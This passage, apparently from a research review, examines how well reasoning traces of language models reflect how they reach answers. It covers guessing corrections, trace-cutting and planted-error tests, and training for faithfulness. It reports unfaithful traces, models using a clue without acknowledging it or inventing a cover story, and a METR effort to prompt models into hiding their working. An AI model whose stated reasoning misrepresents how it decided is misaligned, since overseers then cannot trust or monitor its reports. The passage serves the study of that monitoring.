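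On the altered riddles, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on reasoning than on answers. A model could do this because the judge classified its approach even when its answer was wrong. One altered riddle mentions a railroad crossing and includes the question, "Can you spell that without any T's?" Suppose a model replies, "Yes, 'railroad crossing' has no T's." It has taken the question literally, as the researchers wanted, but their answer is "No", because the word "that" contains a T. The model would get credit for its reasoning but not its answer.

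Literal but wrong answers explain only part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 took only about 22% of the altered riddles literally and looked for a trick in the rest, yet its reasoning score was 43.1%. The researchers found that some altered riddles also have valid trick answers, which their main scoring accepts. Much of the remaining credit probably came from those riddles.

The lower reasoning scores on the genuine riddles may have a similar cause. The researchers classed the expected answers to five of the 30 genuine riddles as literal. One asks what acts like a cat and looks like a cat but is not a cat, and the answer is a kitten. If a model says "a kitten" and the judge treats its explanation as wordplay, its answer is marked right and its reasoning wrong. Claude Opus 4.6's 9.5-point gap on genuine riddles is therefore poor evidence that its reasoning was faulty.

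Altering the riddles exposed a weakness in the models more clearly than marking their explanations did. The models' answer scores on the altered riddles were low. People answered 80.5% of these riddles correctly, so most were not especially hard, and about 91% of the models' mistakes came from looking for a trick.

### What a gap can mean

A model may get the right answer but lose credit for its reasoning because it guessed or reasoned badly. It may also lose credit because it left out something obvious, it used a valid method that the reference did not include, or the marker made a mistake. Only guessing and bad reasoning clearly count against its ability to reason.

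The possible effect of guessing can be estimated without reading any traces, using a correction long applied to multiple-choice exams. Suppose a model either solves a question properly or picks blindly from *m* options. If its accuracy is *A*, the share of questions it solves properly is

(*A* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*).

The following table applies this formula to the average accuracy in the two multiple-choice studies and compares the result with the share of responses that passed on both answer and reasoning:

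| Test | Options | Answer accuracy (%) | Accuracy corrected for guessing (%) | Answer and reasoning accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2 | 61.9 | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| GPQA | 4 | 40.4 | 20.5 | 22.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 68.8 | 61.0 | 57.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 54.8 |
| AWS questions | usually 4 | 66.1 | 54.8 | 40.1 |
| QASC | 8 | 67.9 | 63.3 | 48.0 |

On GPQA and StrategyQA, blind guessing could account for the whole average gap. On GPQA, correcting for guessing gives nearly the same result as the judge, so the full scores add little to a corrected estimate of the models' average ability. On QASC and the AWS questions, blind guessing leaves about 15 points of the gap unexplained. A model that can rule out some options before guessing would do better than the formula assumes, which might explain part of the remainder.

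A gap of the right size doesn't prove that models guessed, because faulty working can also lead to a correct answer with some luck. One GPQA question asked how many oxygen atoms are in the product of a chemical reaction. The model named the wrong molecule but gave the right number, because that molecule also has one oxygen atom. Zhang and Nguyen also found cases where a model's calculation matched none of the options and it picked the closest.

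Guessing is unlikely to be the main cause of Pham and colleagues' result. Models answer the multi-passage questions in their own words but choose from options on the logic questions. If blind guessing were the main cause, right answers should follow flawed reasoning much more often on the logic questions than on the multi-passage questions, but they followed it slightly less often. Some multi-passage questions only compare two things, though, so a model could still guess those.

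The studies differ in which other explanations they can exclude:

| Possible explanation | Molfese and colleagues | Zhang and Nguyen | Pham and colleagues | *The Riddle Riddle* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Possible, especially on yes-or-no questions | Possible, especially on GPQA | Unlikely to be the main cause | Unlikely, because the questions are mostly open |
| Faulty reasoning | Found by human markers | Found in examples, but not counted | Found by human markers | Only the general approach is marked |
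| Obvious steps left out | Mostly excluded | Possible | Mostly excluded | Does not affect the mark |
| Valid method not in the reference | Mostly excluded | Possible | Mostly excluded, but true outside facts count as errors | Partly handled by accepting other answers |
| Marking error | Measured against human marks | Not measured | Reduced by using two markers and an adjudicator | Checked on 240 responses |

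Molfese et al. and Pham et al. can mostly rule out omissions and unlisted methods because their markers looked for errors in the steps a model wrote. A short trace could pass if its facts supported its conclusions. Zhang and Nguyen's judge compared each response with an official explanation and was told to distinguish real understanding from "lucky guessing or elimination tricks". A sound argument that eliminated three options, like the elimination trace in the pet puzzle, could therefore lose credit.

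The small models in *ReTraceQA* provide the strongest evidence that accuracy overstates ability. People who read the traces found specific mistakes behind about 30% of the right answers. More than 40% of the errors in each dataset were false claims about the world, such as the claim that leaves are bees' main source of nectar. The smallest models also had the lowest retained shares, as one would expect if their right answers depended more on luck or loose association.

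Even these marks can understate a model's ability, because one false remark fails a whole trace, and the traces averaged about seven or eight steps. The remark might concern an option the model would have rejected anyway. A student who correctly explains why bees visit flowers but adds a mistaken comment about hives has still shown that she can answer the question.

The case that strict marking understates ability is strongest for the Amazon study. Its models had little space to write in, the judge could penalise a valid method, and giving the models a few examples raised some full scores without much change in accuracy. The full scores are better read as the share of questions a model could both answer and explain well enough to satisfy the judge. That ability is useful in a technical adviser, but it depends partly on skill at explaining, so a low score doesn't show that the model couldn't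 reason its way to the answer.

The choice of questions also affects the gap. In the arithmetic study by Puduppully and colleagues, invalid traces became much more common among right answers as problems got deeper. So a 20-point drop on one test can't be used to adjust a model's accuracy on another.

Evaluators could better choose between the two readings by testing which score predicts performance on new questions. They could give reworded or harder versions of the same problems to two models with the same accuracy but different retained shares. If the model with the higher retained share did better, its extra marks would probably reflect ability. If the two did equally well, the extra marks would look more like a difference in how the models write. None of the four studies in the table makes this comparison.

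## Whether the stated facts produced the answer

A model that has memorised the answer to the pet puzzle could write the full derivation and earn a joint score of 1. The score can't show whether the derivation produced the answer, so researchers test causal faithfulness by changing the trace or the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Two of the most common tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the first, researchers cut a trace after each sentence and ask the model for its answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three sentences probably did not produce it. In the second, another model rewrites one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continues from there.

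The answer to one question clearly depended on the text. In the question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its own trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which is one of the options. When the planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using a model with 175 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures below are roughly the average share of answers that changed, taken over all the places where the researchers cut a trace or planted a mistake:

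| Question set | Changed after cutting | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
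| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied on its traces most on the benchmarks where it did worst without them. On ARC Easy, it could answer nearly every question without a trace, and what it wrote in the trace made almost no difference.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the trace is false, because the model might work through the same steps internally before writing them down. They also replaced whole traces with rows of dots to test whether the extra text was just giving the model time for computation it didn't write out. The dots did not improve accuracy.

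To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a written trace, which takes less compute. Among their models with more than 13 billion parameters, the larger ones gave the same answer more often, which the researchers interpreted as less faithful reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, replied that this measure may reflect accuracy more than faithfulness. They repeated the comparison with three other families of models and found a similar pattern in some of them. But weak models often favour one letter whatever the question, so they can give the same answer twice without considering the question. Bentham and colleagues therefore divided the score by how often a model kept the same letter when they shuffled the options. After this correction,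 accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the score, up from 2.5%, and the more accurate models looked less faithful.

Some of that correlation probably comes from the correction itself. Suppose two models always give the same answer with and without a trace, on questions with four options. One always picks A, so it keeps its letter after every shuffle and scores 1 / 1 = 1. The other always picks the right answer, which keeps its letter in only a quarter of shuffles, so it scores 1 / 0.25 = 4. The corrected score rises with accuracy even though neither model uses its trace. Bentham and colleagues also tested only the measure that stands in for the cutting and mistake tests, not those tests themselves. Their warning still applies to those tests to some extent, since a model that can answer without a trace is less likely to change its answer when someone damages the trace.

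### Planting a wrong argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, February 2026) plants a whole argument instead of a single mistake. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer to each of 8,499 problems. After GPT-5 screened the arguments, the researchers kept 7,186 problems on code, mathematics, logic, tables, biomedical abstracts, law and the review of scientific papers.

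A model first answers each problem normally. The researchers then put the flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. A judge, again o3, decides which answer each part of the output supports. Han and colleagues call this the part's stance. The judge's stances had an F1 of 0.952 against human annotations.

A model counts as faithful on a problem only if it meets two conditions:

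- **Consistent stance:** In both outputs, each part supports the same answer as the text before it, or identifies the specific flaw that justifies a change.
- **Causal influence:** The planted argument changes either the answer that the model's own reasoning supports or the final answer.

They score only cases in which the planted argument disagrees with the model's normal reasoning, which was about 73% of them.

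In the pet puzzle, suppose a model normally reasons its way to "Cy", and the planted argument concludes that Ana owns the dog. The definitions give these results:

| What the model does next | Consistent stance | Causal influence | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers "Ana" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons toward "Ana" but answers "Cy" without explanation | No | Yes | No |
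| Ignores the argument, starts again and answers "Cy" | No | No | No |
| Points out that dogs have fur and answers "Cy" | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a problem with the measure, which gives a model credit for accepting the planted error and reasoning consistently from it. A model that finds the error, explains it and returns to the right answer has done what most people would want, but it fails because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed.

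Han and colleagues tested twelve open reasoning models and found 49.7% of cases unfaithful. In most of these cases, the model's stance was inconsistent after the planted argument. Inconsistency was comparatively rare in the models' normal outputs, so the 49.7% does not measure how often ordinary traces misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

Qwen3-32B had the highest faithfulness score, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small the lowest, at 26.1%. Larger models did not reliably do better:

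| Model family | Smaller model (% faithful) | Larger model (% faithful) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B and 32B) | 42.0 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (7B and 32B) | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama (8B and 70B) | 58.5 | 56.5 |
| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 32.1 | 27.5 |

The gap between the two Qwen3 models is partly an artefact, because the smaller one often wrote no reasoning on the paper reviews and scored 3.1% there.

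Scores were lowest on code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest on law (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that models often correct a mathematical error without saying so because the solution can't work otherwise, whereas a legal argument can reach more than one conclusion. The problem in the last row of the puzzle table may add to the difference, since a capable model is more likely to catch a planted error in arithmetic than in a legal judgment.

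They also compared faithfulness with accuracy for each combination of model and task. After they controlled for average differences between models and between tasks, the correlation was 0.090, with a 95% interval from −0.141 to 0.312. There is no clear association, but the interval is wide enough that accuracy could account for up to about a tenth of the remaining variation. The planted arguments also support only wrong answers, so a model that follows one coherently counts as faithful but wrong, which lowers the correlation. Because the comparison uses averages, it can't show whether a right answer on a particular problem is more likely to come with a faithful trace.

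### Traces that convince an outsider and traces the model uses

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties a good trace should have. It should let an outsider reach the answer, and it should affect the model's own answer. A trace can have only one of these, since a model may write a clear derivation it never used or depend on notes too vague for anyone else to follow.

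Their measure of causal importance extends the cutting test. They cut the trace after every token and record the probability *p*ₖ that the model then gives its final answer. They compare each *p*ₖ with the probability after the full trace, *p*ₜ, using a measure of difference called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is 0 when the two are equal:

causal importance = average over all *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ).

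If the model's probability of answering "Cy" is 0.95 before it writes anything and 0.97 at the end, the score is close to 0.

For the other property, sufficiency, they delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini. It predicts the answer once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. In the pet puzzle, both the full derivation and the elimination would probably pass. The guess would probably fail, since nobody could work out who the owner is from "sounds like a dog owner".

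This test is looser than an all-facts score because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a trace can pass without every necessary step. A trace that copied out the clues would also pass if GPT-4o-mini could solve the puzzle from them.

The researchers applied both measures before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and rewarded attempts become more likely. The reward depended only on the answer. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of generated problem. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote the trace.

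Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57) but had no clear link with causal importance (0.17). Both properties improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On one task that involved rotating, cropping and mirroring smaller matrices of numbers, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to general plans that left out the intermediate matrices.

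To test whether the traces helped the model answer correctly, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended low, immediate answers were about five points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the model that wrote traces was 18 points more accurate. Bhambri and colleagues trained student models on deliberately wrong traces, and these models also gave many right answers without sound written working.

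These results come from small models on artificial tasks, so the proportions may not carry over to frontier models. But they show that rising accuracy and convincing traces aren't evidence that the traces produced the answers.

### When the model has to show its work

A model can't ignore its reasoning trace if it needs one to solve the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.

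The study builds on an experiment by Anthropic, which gave models a hard question along with a clue to the answer. If a model answered correctly without mentioning the clue, Anthropic counted its trace as unfaithful. METR found this inference unreliable on multiple-choice questions. It ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 such questions without any clues. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and it got 16 of those right the second time.

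METR therefore used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those a model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some state the answer, while others require the reader to do a calculation or solve a puzzle to find it. In one, the reader has to solve a puzzle in an email about a donkey eating pasta and then add 4 to the solution.

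To measure a clue's difficulty, METR gave the model only that clue and asked it to answer immediately. METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning if the model was right at most 1% of the time. It also dropped any clue that the model couldn't reliably solve even with written reasoning.

METR judged the traces by two standards. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge that it used the clue, while under the relaxed one it can instead show every major step of working the clue out. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and a model claims it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. It fails the strict standard because it invents a dream instead of acknowledging the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows all the arithmetic.

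The models often failed the strict standard, even on difficult clues. But under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures among 21,272 traces for clues that required written reasoning. The true number may be a little higher, because people reviewed only the traces that a judge model had flagged. METR also had expert prompters spend 119 hours looking for instructions that would make models hide their working. The prompters succeeded on easy clues but not on hard ones.

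A detector could identify clue use from the traces even when they did not mention the clue. Given the problem and the trace, but not the clue, it identified 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used one. It also correctly classified 96.2% of the cases in which a model had solved an easier problem without using a clue.

The setting was artificial. The prompts told models to use the clues because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise tended to ignore them. This instruction may have made the models more open about what they were doing. METR also warns that prompting may not bring out a model's full ability to hide its reasoning.

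Han and colleagues found the lowest faithfulness in mathematics and code, where written work should matter most. This seems to conflict with METR's result, but the two experiments test different things. A model that needs written reasoning can still ignore a planted argument and write its own, which Han and colleagues count as a failure. Some of their problems are also school-level arithmetic that a strong model may be able to solve without writing anything.

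When a solution needs many facts, METR's finding suggests that a complete trace is better evidence that the stated facts produced the answer if those facts are harder. By the same calculation as for long fact lists, a model that can establish each fact without writing it down with probability *q* has a *qⁿ* chance of establishing all *n* that way. With *q* = 0.5, seven facts bring that chance below METR's 1% limit. With *q* = 0.8 it takes 21 facts, and with *q* = 0.95 it takes 90. A large number of facts therefore offers little assurance if each one is easy.

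A model also needs to write down only what it can't compute internally. If it can handle two facts at a time, it might write down every second one in a list of eight. Its all-facts score would then be 0, even though its answer depended on the trace. The argument also doesn't apply when a model can reach the answer without the facts, through recall, a lucky guess or a shortcut.

An evaluator can estimate how common such bypasses could be by also having the model answer without a trace. If accuracy is *A* with a trace and *D* without one, then at most *D* / *A* of the model's right answers with a trace are on problems it also solved without one. For Lanham and colleagues' model, that limit is 28 / 43, or 65%, on AQuA and 100% on ARC Easy. For a clue that a model solves 95% of the time with a trace and 1% without, it is about 1%. A high joint score on such a clue is therefore much stronger evidence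 that the stated facts produced the answer than a high joint score on AQuA or ARC Easy.

### Rewarding supported steps

Training on answers alone can leave traces that are vague or don't affect the answer, so Yu and colleagues also rewarded either sufficiency or causal importance. Rewarding either one improved both, while accuracy stayed about the same as with rewards for answers only. A model could have raised its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its trace. When the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question before scoring, part of the improvement remained, so the traces had become more useful to a reader.

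In *FaithRL* (February 2026), Gui, Li and colleagues reward both a model's answer and the support for its individual steps. They trained models on questions that require several linked facts. Some of these questions had no answer in the supplied documents, so the right response was "I don't know".

The reward for an answer depends on the model's record before training. If the model answered a share *x* of questions correctly and a share *y* incorrectly, each right answer scores *y*, each wrong answer scores −*x*, and declining an answerable question scores zero. Answering such a question therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above *x* / (*x* + *y*). For Qwen2.5-7B on the MuSiQue questions, *x* was 59.2% and *y* was 16.3%, so the chance of being right would need to be at least 78%.

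A verifier then compares each step with a list of the evidence the question requires. In attempts that did better than average, only supported steps earn credit, and in the others, only unsupported steps incur a penalty. Because the verifier ignores missing facts, this part of the reward is closer to a measure of step validity than of fact recall.

These are the average results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions. The last column is what remains after right and wrong answers, which is the share of answerable questions that the model declined:

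| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Wrongly declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| Reward for right answers only | 82.8 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| New answer reward, no step check | 79.8 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| Step check, ordinary answer reward | 77.8 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Full FaithRL | 82.4 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

FaithRL halved the number of wrong answers compared with the ordinary reward, but the share of right answers hardly changed. The model mostly declined to answer questions it would otherwise have got wrong. This helps users, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning. The result for a Llama model was more encouraging, as its share of right answers rose from 80.7% to 84.3%.

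Gui and colleagues also publish counts that come close to a joint score. A judge, Llama-3.3-70B, checked the Qwen model's traces on 39,876 problems before and after training:

| Traces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used all the required evidence | 10,288 (25.8%) | 15,392 (38.6%) |
| Used all the required evidence and gave the right answer | 7,497 (18.8%) | 14,036 (35.2%) |
| Counted as strictly faithful | 14,355 (36.0%) | 10,208 (25.6%) |

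The model learned to include more of the evidence. The second row nearly doubled, which is more than one would expect from the training reward for individual steps. But the number of strictly faithful traces, in which every step must agree with the documents, fell by more than a quarter, even though the share of faithful steps had risen from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Longer traces might explain part of this conflict, since one unsupported step disqualifies a whole trace, or the two checks may apply different standards.

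The improvement extended to mathematics problems outside the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, 68.3% of the steps accompanying right answers matched the reference solutions, compared with 52.3% for the model trained only on answers. Gui and colleagues conclude that the gains come from better reasoning instead of lucky guesses. That is a reasonable inference about the quality of the written steps, but a match with the reference solution is not evidence that a step produced the answer. Cutting or corrupting the new traces would directly test whether the steps produced the answers.

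### Improving one measure and checking the others

If several tests all measured causal faithfulness, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in May in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a method called FaithMATE. They had three small models write 40 traces for each question and scored the traces on one measure. They then trained each model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

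Four of their six measures alter the trace by cutting it short, planting a mistake in it, replacing it with dots or paraphrasing it. If the trace is faithful, the first three changes should make the original answer less likely, while a paraphrase should leave the answer the same because it keeps the meaning. The fifth measure compares the words of the question that matter for the trace with those that matter for the answer. The sixth alters the model by making it unlearn the content of one step, then checks whether its answer changes.

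Among the four measures that alter the trace, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the direction of change were random, about 36 would improve. The measures overlap, but not enough for one to replace another. Training on planted mistakes worsened results on paraphrases in 8 of 12 cases. A model that learns to react to every change in its trace may also react to harmless rewording.

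Training on the unlearning measure improved the trace-altering and word-comparison measures more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. But it is slow, taking about 20 minutes per question, while cutting a trace takes a fraction of a second.

On LogiQA, faithfulness scores improved, but accuracy rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose by six to eight points on average, and it improved in every training run, whichever measure the researchers chose. That gain may therefore come more from practice on this kind of question than from faithfulness.

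In one of their examples, a model was asked for a good strategy to improve health and given the fact that rest is good for health. It chose "a spa trip" but wrote that spas are mainly for beauty treatments and stress reduction. After training, it chose the same answer and wrote that a spa trip implies rest. Sun and colleagues found that much of the improvement on the trace-altering measures came from reasoning that agreed better with the answer, as in this example. The second explanation is better, and it would also satisfy a checker looking for the fact about rest. But the model was right both times, so the better explanation does not show that it had become better at finding the answer.

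Merging two trained versions of a model produced much larger gains on some measures. For Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, merging the version trained on cut traces with the one trained on dots raised the score for cut traces from 0.12 to 0.38. The score for paraphrases, which should be close to zero, worsened from −0.02 to −0.04. Anyone who tested only the cut traces would have concluded that the model's reasoning had become three times as faithful.
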